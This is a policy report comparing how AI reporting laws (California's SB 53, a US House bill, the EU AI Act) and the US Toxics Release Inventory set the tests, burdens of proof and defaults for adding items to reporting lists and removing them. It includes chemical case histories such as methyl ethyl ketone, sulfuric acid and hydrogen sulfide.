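# Criteria and burden of proof for adding and removing AI capabilities from mandatory reporting lists

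## What a mandatory reporting list is and who has to prove what

A mandatory reporting list is a legal list or threshold that sets what a company must report to a government. Governments have long kept such lists for toxic chemicals, and since 2023 they have begun writing them for artificial intelligence. An AI developer may have to file a report because it used more than a set amount of computation to train a model, because something went wrong with the model, or because the model has a dangerous capability. A dangerous capability is something the model can do that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

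Suppose a regulator is deciding whether the ability to help a novice grow a dangerous virus belongs on the list. In one trial, novices with an AI model got further through the laboratory work than novices with only a search engine. Another team repeated the trial and found no difference. Given these results, the regulator could properly refuse to add the capability if it is unlisted, or to remove it if it is already listed. The outcome depends on which party must supply the evidence, how strong that evidence must be, and what happens when it is inconclusive.

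### What a reporting duty requires

According to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a duty to report serious incidents has four elements: a body that receives the report, a trigger, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. If any of these is missing, the authority cannot enforce the duty in practice. Half of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, which exclude the United States and China, had no duty to report serious incidents.

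The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has all four. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a developer that fails to comply. The report is short and gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Filing it does not oblige the developer to withdraw the model.

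Unlike a reporting duty, a licence makes the developer wait for permission, and a ban prohibits the activity altogether. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of proposed international AI agreements, separates "strict" thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Under one of the proposals it compares, states would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and license or monitor those above 10^22. A ban also needs a much larger enforcement system than a reporting duty. In the regime that *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes, governments would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new ones and restrict some research.

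A government can also require developers to justify their conduct, which is stricter than requiring a report but less strict than a ban. Reuters reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that in September 2026 US senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable precautions, and whether to involve the federal courts when the government wants to block a release. A reporting duty alone doesn't let the government demand such proof or block a release. Representative Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would even bar governments from using a report to regulate the developer that sent it, though they could still use it to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty.

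A government can reasonably require less evidence to demand a report than to impose a ban, because a report has so few consequences. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) makes this point about a hypothetical government-run AI project, arguing that staff should have to report a capability well before it reaches the level at which work must stop. A reporting list built this way will include capabilities that nobody has shown to be intolerable, and some that later turn out to be harmless. How far the light burden of reporting should also affect removal depends on how much harm comes from wrongly keeping a capability on the list and from wrongly removing one.

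### What AI laws put on their lists

Lawmakers can list capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws; models, by name or size; developers, usually by revenue; uses, such as sorting job applicants; and incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Most laws combine several of these. For example, SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, puts heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, and defines four kinds of reportable incident.

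Few laws list capabilities directly. Schwab and colleagues counted 127 prohibitions in twenty jurisdictions, of which 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. None has a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous capability at which it takes effect. Prohibitions are not reporting duties, but people drafting either must choose whether to name a use, a capability or an outcome. The US reporting rules under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 also lacked a capability threshold. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to disclose the results of their safety tests, but, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, they did not have to run particular tests or report that a particular capability had emerged.

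The House bill is an exception. Developers would have to report within seven days capabilities that could materially help with cyberattacks on important systems or with building chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They would also have to report evidence that a model can, unprompted, speed up or automate AI research in ways that could have serious implications for security. The commerce secretary could add further capabilities by rulemaking.

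Most other lawmakers cover capabilities indirectly, in one of two ways. One is through a definition of harm. An earlier draft of SB 53 defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but the drafters folded that definition into "catastrophic risk", according to the official bill analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Expert-level help with a biological weapon now counts as part of a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The disputed virus trial would not be a reportable incident under this law because it has caused no harm. It might still appear in the summaries large developers must send the state, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

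The other route is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation that stands in for capability. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the usual reason for using one, which is that people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and two experts are unlikely to disagree about that number the way they disagree about a virology trial. But the threshold is a crude measure of risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned before SB 53, acknowledges that most risks vary continuously while thresholds set discrete boundaries.

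The capabilities that a fixed compute threshold covers also change over time. Barnett collects estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about a ninth of that in two years. Developers can also get more out of a small model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model run this way, and notes that the EU, US and British thresholds all ignore computation spent after training. A dangerous capability can therefore fall outside a reporting duty without any official deciding to remove it or anyone producing evidence that it is safe.

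### Removing a model and deleting a category

Removing one model from a list requires different evidence from deleting a capability category. For a single model, the developer might show that it miscounted the operations or that the model lacks the abilities its size suggests. Some laws, including the EU's rules for systemic-risk models, use a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion the law draws automatically unless the affected party disproves it. If the developer succeeds, that model comes off the list, but the category still applies to other models. Deleting the category ends the reporting duty under it for every developer, including developers of models that do not exist yet, so tests of today's models cannot be enough to justify it.

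Raising a compute threshold falls in between. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules, cites a May 2026 count of three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would have removed those fifteen or so models from the list all at once, without individual review. CSIS suggests that months without serious incidents might justify such a move. That is rather weak evidence on its own, because safeguards that developers adopted while their models were on the list may have helped prevent incidents.

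A regulator might delete a whole category for several reasons, each requiring a different kind of proof. It may have listed a capability that was never hazardous, for example because the original test measured the wrong thing or experts overestimated how useful the model's help was. Or defences may have improved since the listing. If software makers repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, models may be as good as ever at finding flaws, but attackers can do less damage with what they find. A capability test cannot measure this change, so the regulator would need evidence of how quickly repairs reach hospitals and power companies.

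The same help may also be freely available elsewhere. California's SB 53 includes a version of this ground. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a foundation model being a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer can therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot. Without that limit, each company's release would help justify the next one.

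Two further grounds for removing a capability have little to do with danger. The first is that nobody may be able to measure the capability. In most of the testing rules that Schwab and colleagues examined, the drafters named a kind of test but did not specify the threshold, the benchmark or what counts as failure. Developers cannot reliably comply with a category this vague. However, failure to measure a danger is not evidence that the danger is absent, and clarifying the definition may be better than deleting the category. The second ground is that another item on the list may already cover the capability. The regulator has to check that the overlap is complete, because if the remaining item applies only after somebody has been hurt, deleting the other one removes the early warning.

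### Criteria, burdens, standards and defaults

The listing criterion is the test an item must meet to go on the list. In the House bill, the criterion for weapons is whether a capability "could materially enable or accelerate" their development, acquisition or use by people who could not otherwise manage it, at a level that could pose serious risks to national security or public safety. The removal criterion is the test for taking an item off the list. It can be the reverse of the listing criterion, or it can be harder or easier to meet. If lawmakers write no removal criterion, deleting an item may take a new law.

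The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence falls short. A law may place it on the regulator when a capability is added to the list and on the petitioning company when one is removed. Campaigners for international AI "red lines" would place it on developers from the start, requiring a company to show before release that its model lacks a specified dangerous capability. This is hard to prove because a failed attempt to demonstrate the capability may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough, whereas one good demonstration can prove that a model has it.

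The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. "More likely than not" is a low standard and "beyond reasonable doubt" is a very high one. "Sufficient evidence" could mean almost any level of proof until an agency or a court interprets it. The House bill requires a developer to report once it "knows, or reasonably believes" that something reportable has occurred. This standard applies to the developer's report about its own model and does not set how much evidence the commerce secretary needs to add a new capability to the list.

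The default is what happens to an item if nobody acts or the evidence is inconclusive. Very often the default is that the list stays as it is, which explains the regulator's two refusals in the virus case. If "sufficient evidence" means at least 80% confidence, the regulator can add a capability only when the chance that it meets the listing criterion is at least 80%, and delete it only when that chance is at most 20%. After two conflicting trials, the regulator might put the chance at 50%. An unlisted capability then stays off the list and a listed one stays on, even though the rule sets the same standard for additions and removals. A higher standard widens the range of probabilities in which the list doesn't change, so the outcome depends more on whether the capability was already listed.

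Laws that are otherwise alike can also have different defaults. Suppose two countries both list help with growing dangerous viruses. In each, the regulator gathers the evidence itself, applies the same criterion and needs "sufficient evidence" for any finding. In the first country, the capability stays listed until the regulator finds that it no longer meets the criterion. The second country's law has a sunset, a rule under which the listing expires on a set date unless the regulator renews it, which requires a finding that the capability still meets the criterion. When that date arrives, both regulators have read the same two trials and agree on the facts, but neither can make a finding either way. Developers in the first country therefore keep reporting, while those in the second stop.

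### Where adding and removing can differ

In this report, a law has an asymmetric burden if the test, the standard of proof, the burden or the default differs between adding an item and removing one. The term is a little loose, since the burden in the strict sense is only one of the four. The table gives the question to ask about each law, with invented examples.

| Place | Question | Example of an asymmetric rule |
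|---|---|---|
| Test | Must an item meet different conditions to go on and to come off? | One kind of harm is enough for listing, but removal requires the absence of every kind |
| Standard of proof | Must the evidence be stronger in one direction? | "Credible evidence" is enough to add, but only "clear and convincing evidence" to remove |
| Burden of proof | Who must supply the evidence in each direction? | The regulator pays for tests before adding, and a developer pays for them before removal |
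| Default | What happens in each direction if nobody acts or the evidence is inconclusive? | A proposal to add takes effect after 180 days of silence, while a petition to remove lapses |

The four need not all favor the same side. A legislature might set a very demanding removal criterion and put the whole burden on the developer, but also attach a three-year sunset. A developer with a weak case can then skip the petition and wait for the listing to expire, and the regulator has to pay for new trials to keep the capability on the list.

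## The US Toxics Release Inventory: adding and deleting chemicals

AI reporting laws are too new to show how governments handle requests to remove an item from the list. The US has handled such requests for forty years under the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic chemicals that factories release or dispose of. Congress created the inventory in 1986, in section 313 of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, and set separate tests for adding and deleting chemicals. Companies, environmental groups and state officials have argued over those tests ever since, sometimes in court.

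Listing a chemical creates only a duty to report, as with the AI duties in the previous section. A factory with at least ten full-time employees must file a yearly form for each listed chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it, or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds. It may estimate its releases from data it already has. In *National Oilseed Processors Ass'n v. Browner*, a federal trial court ruling, Kessler (1996) called the law "simply a reporting statute", since it doesn't restrict how anyone makes, uses or disposes of a chemical.

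### The tests for adding and deleting

The text of section 313 is in the U.S. Code's *Toxic chemical release forms*. It lets the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) add a chemical on finding "sufficient evidence to establish any one" of three criteria:

- The acute criterion covers significant short-term harm to people, at concentrations likely to occur outside the factory's boundary because of regular releases.
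- The chronic criterion covers cancer, birth defects, and serious or irreversible conditions such as neurological disorders.
- The environmental criterion covers significant harm to the environment from a chemical's toxicity, alone or together with its tendency to persist or to build up in living things.

Each criterion requires only that the chemical "can reasonably be anticipated to cause" the harm. According to Kessler, the EPA may therefore list a chemical whose effects it cannot prove to a scientific certainty.

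The EPA may delete a chemical if "there is not sufficient evidence to establish any of the criteria". The standard of proof is the same for listing and deletion, but listing requires sufficient evidence on only one criterion, while deletion requires showing that the evidence falls short on all three. This makes the EPA more likely to err on the side of listing. Suppose that for a harmless chemical the EPA has a 10% chance of wrongly finding sufficient evidence on each criterion, and that the three errors are independent. The chance of at least one error, which is enough to keep the chemical on the list, is then 27%.

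However, the deletion test doesn't require proof that a chemical is safe. Section 313 also lacks the middle band of probabilities where the list stayed unchanged in the earlier virus example. If "sufficient" means an 80% chance, a chemical with a 50% chance of meeting each criterion fails the addition test and passes the deletion test.

The EPA has sometimes described the deletion test more strictly than Congress wrote it. The EPA's *Hydrogen Sulfide; Community Right-to-Know Toxic Chemical Release Reporting* (2011) says that to remove a chemical, the agency must "demonstrate that none of the criteria are met". The statute requires only a finding that there is too little evidence that any of them is met. The difference matters most for little-studied chemicals, which could qualify for deletion under the statute but not under the EPA's version of the test.

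Congress took the first list, of 309 chemicals and 20 chemical categories, from existing lists in Maryland and New Jersey without applying the criteria. The EPA may first check the evidence on one of these against the criteria when someone petitions to delete it. Chemicals listed on environmental grounds may not make up more than 25% of the total, and this limit can keep a chemical off the list however strong the evidence is.

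When the EPA adds chemicals on its own initiative, it has to assemble the evidence itself. Kessler describes how it did this for a large expansion in 1994. The staff began with twelve existing lists containing more than 1,500 chemicals and removed some, such as those already on the inventory or previously rejected, leaving 1,031. They then screened for production volume and briefly checked toxicity data, which eliminated another 648. They reviewed the scientific studies on the remaining 383, proposed 313 and listed 286. Where no single study was decisive, they weighed all the available studies together, including those that found no effect.

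Industry groups sued, arguing that the EPA should have considered exposure, meaning how much of a chemical people are likely to encounter. Kessler ruled for the EPA, holding that it must consider exposure only under the acute criterion, because only that criterion mentions concentrations beyond the factory boundary. Under the other two, the agency may list a chemical for the harm it can do, even if no one nearby is likely to receive a harmful dose. The ruling relied partly on the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, which the Supreme Court ended in 2024. It also relied on courts' reluctance to choose between conflicting scientific studies, which makes it hard for a company to overturn a listing on scientific grounds.

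### Petitions, the 180-day clock and the governor's default

Anyone may petition the EPA to add or delete a chemical. Within 180 days the agency must either begin a rulemaking or publish its reasons for refusing. If it does neither, the petitioner can sue to get an answer, but the list stays the same in the meantime. The delay therefore helps companies that oppose adding a chemical and hurts those that want one deleted.

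The default reverses when a state governor petitions to add a chemical. The chemical joins the list within 180 days unless the EPA begins a rulemaking or publishes an explanation of why the petition doesn't meet the test. The criteria are the same, and the default helps the governor only if the EPA does neither. The EPA handles a governor's petition to delete a chemical like anyone else's. A rule from EPA (2012) clarified that the elected leaders of Native American tribes may also petition, and the regulation, as FindLaw reproduces it, gives their petitions to add a chemical the same default.

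Governors can also use all three criteria, whereas section 313 mentions only the acute and chronic ones for ordinary petitioners. A conservation group with proof that a chemical kills fish, but no evidence that it harms people, would have to persuade a governor to petition or hope that the EPA acted on its own. The EPA can still refuse a company's deletion petition on environmental grounds alone. In 2012, DuPont's crop protection business asked it to delete chlorsulfuron, a herbicide. The agency refused in 2013 because the chemical is toxic to aquatic plants, according to EPA's *Petition to Delete Chlorsulfuron from TRI Chemical List*.

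### Methyl ethyl ketone and the meaning of "toxic"

Methyl ethyl ketone is an industrial solvent that was on the original 1986 list. In 1996 the chemical industry's trade association petitioned to delete it. The EPA accepted that the solvent did not meet the acute criterion and that its toxic effects appeared only at fairly high doses. It still refused the petition in 1998, because the solvent's vapour helps to form ozone in the lower atmosphere, which harms people and the environment. Industry had released nearly 80 million pounds of the solvent into the air in 1994.

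Nobody disputed that ozone is toxic or that the solvent helps form it, but the parties disagreed about whether a chemical meets the criteria when the harm comes from a second chemical it helps create. The EPA pointed out that the word "toxicity" appears in the environmental criterion but not in the chronic one, and argued that "cause" could include indirect effects.

The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this reading. Judge Williams (2005), in *American Chemistry Council v. Johnson*, wrote that a listed chemical must at a minimum "cause harm via exposure" to the chemical itself. Section 313 uses the term "toxic chemical" throughout, and almost every definition the court consulted involved exposure. The EPA's definition also had no obvious limit, and the agency's lawyer conceded that it would allow water to be listed. Williams added that reports on the solvent would do little to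 help the factory's neighbours, since the ozone may form hundreds of miles away. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to order the EPA to delete the chemical.

The association won because the court interpreted the criterion in a way that made the evidence about ozone irrelevant. It did not produce a better study than the EPA's.

### Acetonitrile and sulfuric acid

BP's attempts to have acetonitrile, another solvent, deleted show that meeting any one criterion is enough to keep a chemical listed. EPA's *Acetonitrile Petition* recounts that BP Chemicals and a second company petitioned in 1998. The agency refused the following year on the grounds that acetonitrile could cause neurological damage and death in people and that it contributed to ozone. BP petitioned again in 2002, arguing that death from long-term exposure was not a realistic concern and citing the EPA's own air quality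 office, which had concluded that acetonitrile was not reactive enough to contribute to ozone. The EPA refused again in 2013, relying only on chronic health effects. By then the ruling on methyl ethyl ketone had made the ozone argument unusable, but the health ground was sufficient by itself.

In December 1990, American Cyanamid, a chemical manufacturer, asked EPA to limit sulfuric acid reporting to aerosols, meaning airborne forms such as mists and vapours. EPA agreed in *Sulfuric Acid; Toxic Chemical Release Reporting; Community Right-To-Know* (1995). It found that the aerosols met the listing criteria but that the other forms did not, since people were unlikely to encounter the concentrated acid outside a factory except after an accident.

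Environmental groups objected that the EPA had not proved the other forms harmless. The Environmental Defense Fund pointed to the agency's own accident records, in which about half of the sulfuric acid accidents involved environmental damage. Two other groups complained that the EPA had no figures for how acidic typical releases were. The agency admitted that its original proposal had included no such figures, and that its later estimates left out the natural processes that can neutralise acid after a spill.

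The EPA deleted the non-aerosol forms of sulfuric acid despite objections. It had reviewed accident records and found only a few cases with evidence of environmental harm, such as fish kills, and it had found no information indicating a risk under ordinary conditions. The EPA added that it was not suggesting that sulfuric acid was "safe". In practice, the agency was applying the statutory test, under which a lack of evidence is enough to delete a chemical, while the objectors wanted a stricter test.

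The EPA estimated that the change would mean 4,258 to 5,476 fewer reports a year and save industry $11.1 million to $13.7 million, or roughly $2,500 per report. It also made the deletion effective immediately, the one respect in which removal is easier than addition. Section 313 delays "any revision" of the list until at least the next calendar year, but the EPA read this as applying only to additions, reasoning that nobody benefits from further reports on a chemical that meets none of the criteria. Factories therefore did not have to report the releases they had already made in 1994.

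### Hydrogen sulfide, a listing without reports

In December 1993 the EPA listed hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas, after the governor of New York and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned for it. The agency relied on two criteria, long-term harm to the human nervous system and high toxicity to aquatic life. Some companies then complained that they had never had a chance to comment on the nervous system finding, because the original proposal had cited long-term damage to the respiratory system instead. They also wanted the EPA to consider exposure.

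In August 1994 the EPA suspended the reporting duty while it looked into these complaints, although it believed that the toxicity to aquatic life justified the listing by itself. Hydrogen sulfide stayed on the list, but no factory had to report it during the suspension, which lasted until October 2011. The first reports were due in July 2013, almost two decades after the listing.

When the EPA lifted the suspension, the evidence supported its original decision. Laboratory animals had suffered damage to the nervous system at 20 parts per million and to the upper respiratory tract at 30. Concentrations of 0.015 to 0.045 milligrams per litre had killed half the fish in four-day tests. Companies had asked for an exposure analysis, but the EPA declined because it said a chemical this toxic didn't need one. The suspension had the same practical effect as a deletion for seventeen years, although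 the EPA never found that the gas met the deletion test.

### The petition for 25 chemicals

In May 2014 the Toxics Use Reduction Institute, a research centre at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, petitioned the EPA to add 25 chemicals. US companies made or imported at least a million pounds of each chemical a year. For each one, the institute named the criterion it met and cited a classification by another body, such as the International Agency for Research on Cancer or the European Commission.

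The institute also explained that manufacturers were replacing listed solvents with n-propyl bromide, a hazardous chemical that was not on the list. They took its absence as confirmation that it was safer, and did not properly control emissions or workers' exposure.

By April 2021 the EPA had still not answered. Earthjustice (2021), a group of environmental lawyers, gave notice on behalf of five organisations that they would sue. The EPA responded to the petition that October, and in November 2022 it added 12 of the chemicals. EPA's *Toxics Use Reduction Institute (TURI) Petition to Add 25 Chemicals* explains what happened to the other 13. The agency had already listed three, including n-propyl bromide, through separate actions. It left out one because production figures suggested that no factory would have to file a report. It refused the remaining nine because the available data were insufficient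 to show that they met the criteria.

The EPA did not find that these nine chemicals were safe. If they had been on the 1986 list, the wording of section 313 would have allowed the agency to delete them because of the same lack of data. But factories would have continued to report them until somebody asked for a deletion or the EPA started the process itself. How the chemicals were treated in 2022 therefore depended on whether Congress had happened to list them in 1986.

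The outcome might also have been different if the governor of Massachusetts had submitted the petition. All 25 chemicals, including the nine with too little data, would have joined the list automatically unless the EPA had begun a rulemaking or published a refusal by early November 2014, so the EPA would probably have answered a governor sooner.

The EPA normally missed its 180-day deadline for answering petitions. The table compares the dates of six petitions with the dates of the EPA's first formal answers.

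| Petition | Filed | First formal answer | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete non-aerosol sulfuric acid | December 1990 | Proposal to delete, July 1991 | 7 months |
| Delete methyl ethyl ketone | 1996 | Refusal, March 1998 | At least 15 months |
| Delete acetonitrile (first petition) | February 1998 | Refusal, March 1999 | 13 months |
| Delete acetonitrile (second petition) | June 2002 | Refusal, March 2013 | 10 years 8 months |
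| Delete chlorsulfuron | May 2012 | Refusal, November 2013 | 18 months |
| Add 25 chemicals | May 2014 | Response to petition, October 2021 | About 7 years 5 months |

These disputed cases may not be typical of petitions, but they suggest that a deadline has little force if missing it doesn't change the list.

### Automatic listing of PFAS

Congress removed the EPA's discretion over listing for some PFAS, a large family of synthetic fluorine compounds, many of which persist for a very long time in the environment. A defence spending law of December 2019 put several PFAS on the list directly and set triggers for adding others. The triggers are in the U.S. Code's *Additions to toxics release inventory*. When the EPA completes a toxicity value for one of these chemicals, an official figure for how toxic it is, the chemical joins the list on the following 1 January. Other triggers depend on rules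 the EPA makes about significant new uses of PFAS. The reporting threshold for PFAS listed this way is 100 pounds, compared with the usual 10,000 or 25,000.

The most recent addition is a salt known as PFHxS-Na. The EPA completed its toxicity value in 2025, and the listing took effect on 1 January 2026, bringing the number of reportable PFAS to 206, according to the EPA. The agency published the rule recording the change, *Implementing Statutory Addition of Certain Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)* (2026), only in late February. It explained that it had not asked for public comments because it had "no discretion as to the outcome". A company that wants to prevent such a listing has to act while the EPA is still working on the toxicity value.

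The same law also created a slower route, which gave the EPA two years to decide which other PFAS met the ordinary criteria and up to two more to list them. It should therefore have finished by December 2023. EPA's *Addition of Certain PFAS to the TRI* shows that the agency did not propose these additions until October 2024, and in February 2026 it still described them as a proposal. Meanwhile, the automatic route added seven chemicals for 2024, nine for 2025 and one for 2026.

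The EPA also wants to group similar PFAS into categories and apply the 100-pound threshold to each category as a whole. Currently, a factory can avoid reporting by using less than 100 pounds of each of several related chemicals.

Congress set no automatic trigger for removal, so if the EPA withdrew a toxicity value, the chemical would stay on the list until the agency deleted it by rule. The ordinary deletion test appears to apply, because section 313 now includes these PFAS in the list that the EPA may revise. Completing a toxicity value differs from finding sufficient evidence on one of the three criteria, so a PFAS could in principle meet the deletion test on the day it is automatically listed.

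### How far the comparison with AI holds

Several of these disputes would arise in similar form over AI capabilities. The argument about exposure resembles the question of how to treat a developer's safeguards. A model may be able to help design a weapon but refuse when users ask, just as a factory may hold a dangerous chemical that never reaches its neighbours. Legislators have to decide whether to list what a model can do or what people can get it to do. Section 313's chronic and environmental criteria are based on a chemical's hazard, while its acute criterion is closer to a test of exposure, and companies disputed with the EPA for years over which approach applied.

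The methyl ethyl ketone case is relevant to capabilities that are dangerous mainly because of what they lead to. A model that speeds up AI research may harm nobody directly, but it could help produce a later model that does. If a law let an agency add capabilities that "cause" severe harm, a developer could argue, as the chemical industry did, that the later model causes it. The House bill described earlier avoids this problem by expressly naming the ability to speed up AI research. A regulator could also follow the sulfuric acid example and narrow an entry instead of deleting it, for instance by keeping help with growing viruses on the list while dropping help with general laboratory technique.

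The comparison is weaker in that AI capabilities change quickly and vary between models. A chemical's toxicity doesn't change, even if scientists' knowledge of it does, so the EPA could return to hydrogen sulfide after seventeen years and confirm its original decision. For the same reason, a study of one sample of acetonitrile is evidence about every factory's acetonitrile. AI developers replace their models or connect them to new tools within months, and two companies' models may differ greatly in what they can do. Test results can be out of date before a 180-day deadline expires, let alone after the ten years that BP waited.

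The other important difference is that outsiders can get evidence about chemicals more easily than about AI models. Outside scientists can buy a chemical and test it, and their results accumulate in journals and public databases. The Toxics Use Reduction Institute could therefore build a case for 25 chemicals without help from the companies that made them. AI developers hold most of the data about their models, such as internal test results and records of misuse, as well as the models they have not released. An outside researcher can often test only the public version, with its safeguards switched on.

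This makes the wording of section 313 a risky model for AI. The EPA must base its decision to list a chemical on studies "available to the Administrator", and it may delete a chemical when the evidence is insufficient. Under the same rules, an AI developer could improve its chances of getting a capability deleted by not running a test or not sharing the result. A legislature could deal with this by requiring developers to hand over all relevant test results before asking for a deletion. It could also require a positive finding that the danger has gone, as the EU AI Act does for the high-risk uses on its list.

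## The EU AI Act: high-risk uses and models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains two lists. One, Annex III, covers high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The other covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a short guide to the law, explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change either list without a new law. For high-risk uses, it must apply different tests for adding a use and for removing one. For very large models, the company must prove that its model does not belong on the list.

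Both lists have heavier consequences than the Toxics Release Inventory. Companies that sell a high-risk system will have to manage its risks, document how it works and arrange human oversight, as well as register it in an EU database and report serious incidents. In *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a reprint of the law with an introduction, Smuha (2025) describes the Act as essentially product safety legislation. The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, reduce its risks and protect it from cyberattacks, as well as notify the Commission and report serious incidents. Developers of open-source systemic-risk models have these duties too, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The earlier argument that modest evidence is enough for listing because a report costs little is therefore weaker here.

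### Adding and removing high-risk uses

Annex III groups high-risk uses into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections. EU legislators wrote the original entries. Article 7, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*, sets the rules for changing them. To add a use, the Commission must find that it falls in one of the eight areas and that it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights "equivalent to, or greater than" the risk from the uses already listed.

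The Commission cannot add a use outside the eight areas, however dangerous it is. AI companion apps for lonely people would probably fall outside them. Only the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, could add such a use, by amending the Act.

The Commission may remove a use if it "no longer poses any significant risks" to fundamental rights, health or safety, and removing it does not lower their overall protection under EU law. So the Commission judges a use proposed for removal against a fixed minimum, rather than comparing it with the rest of the list as it does for additions.

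Suppose officials could score the risk of every use from 0 to 10. The least risky use on the list scores 6, and a risk becomes "significant" at 3.

| Risk score | If the use is not on the list | If the use is on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | The Commission may add it | It stays on |
| From 3 to just under 6 | It stays off | It stays on |
| Below 3 | It stays off | The Commission may remove it, if overall protection does not fall |

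If two uses both score 5 and only one is on the list, the Commission can neither remove the listed use nor add the other, although they are equally risky. A better trial could have eliminated the middle band in the earlier virus example, but the band here would remain even if everyone agreed on every score.

The size of the band depends on whether the phrase about uses already listed refers to the average listed use or the least risky one, which Article 7 does not settle. If it refers to the average, and that average is 7.5, the band runs from 3 to 7.5. If it refers to the least risky use, an old entry can make new additions easier. For example, if better technology lowers the risk of a listed use from 6 to 4, the Commission cannot remove it, because 4 is still significant. But that use is now the least risky on the list, so the Commission could add any other use that scores 4.

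Even a use that scores 2 might stay on the list. Removing it would end the duties to register, document and supervise the system, which arguably always lowers protection a little. On that reading, the Commission could hardly ever remove anything. It would be more workable to treat the condition as met when the lost duties did nothing useful, or when other EU law covers the remaining risk. The words "no longer" are also awkward because they suggest that the use was once risky, which fits a use that has become safer better than one that legislators listed by mistake.

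The Commission must weigh the same eleven criteria for both decisions. Several concern the people a system affects: how many it could harm and how badly, whether they can realistically opt out, and whether they are vulnerable or have much less power than the organisation using it. Others concern the system itself, including its purpose, how widely organisations use it, what personal data it processes, and whether a human can override it. The Commission must also consider the system's benefits and whether EU law already prevents the harm or gives victims a remedy.

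The Commission can add a use before any harm has occurred. It can rely on "significant concerns" about likely harm, and "documented allegations" to national authorities can be evidence of those concerns. The same criterion is less helpful for removal, because few complaints about a listed use may mean that it is harmless, that the Act's safeguards are working, or that people don't know an AI system was used to judge them. Another criterion more explicitly favours listing, because it bars the Commission from treating harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible, even if a technical fix exists.

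Unlike the US chemical law, Article 7 gives nobody the right to petition and sets no deadline. The Commission "is empowered" to change the list, so it may decline to add or remove a use even when the conditions for doing so are met. It must review Annex III every year and report to Parliament and the Council, but a company that wants a use deleted can do little except lobby. Formally, the Commission bears the burden of proof for both additions and deletions, and the list stays the same by default.

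The Commission makes additions and removals through delegated acts, which are rules made under powers that legislators have given it. Parliament or the Council can block an addition or a removal within three months, and either institution can extend that period by another three months.

### Exemptions that companies grant themselves

A company can take its own system out of the high-risk class without waiting for the Commission to remove the use from Annex III. Article 6 exempts a system that falls under Annex III if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task (such as spotting duplicate job applications), improve work that a person has already finished, look for unusual patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles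 individuals.

The company judges for itself whether it qualifies for the exemption. Before it sells the system, it must write down its assessment and enter the system in the EU database. It must also hand over the assessment if a national authority asks. The company therefore has to gather the evidence but doesn't need approval. If an authority suspects the assessment is wrong, it has to investigate, and the exemption holds in the meantime.

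In September 2023, during negotiations over the Act, more than a hundred civil society groups signed an open letter calling this arrangement a loophole that would let companies decide whether the law applied to them. Its defenders can answer that the eight areas include a lot of trivial software, and that the written assessment and database entry give authorities a record to check. The strength of this defence depends on how often authorities ask to see the assessments.

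The Commission can change the four conditions by delegated act, and here the Act specifies what evidence it needs:

- To add or modify a condition under Article 6(6), the Commission needs "concrete and reliable evidence" that some systems covered by Annex III do not pose a significant risk.
- To delete a condition under Article 6(7), it needs "concrete and reliable evidence" that the deletion is necessary to maintain the level of protection.
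- Under Article 6(8), no change in either direction may lower the overall level of protection.

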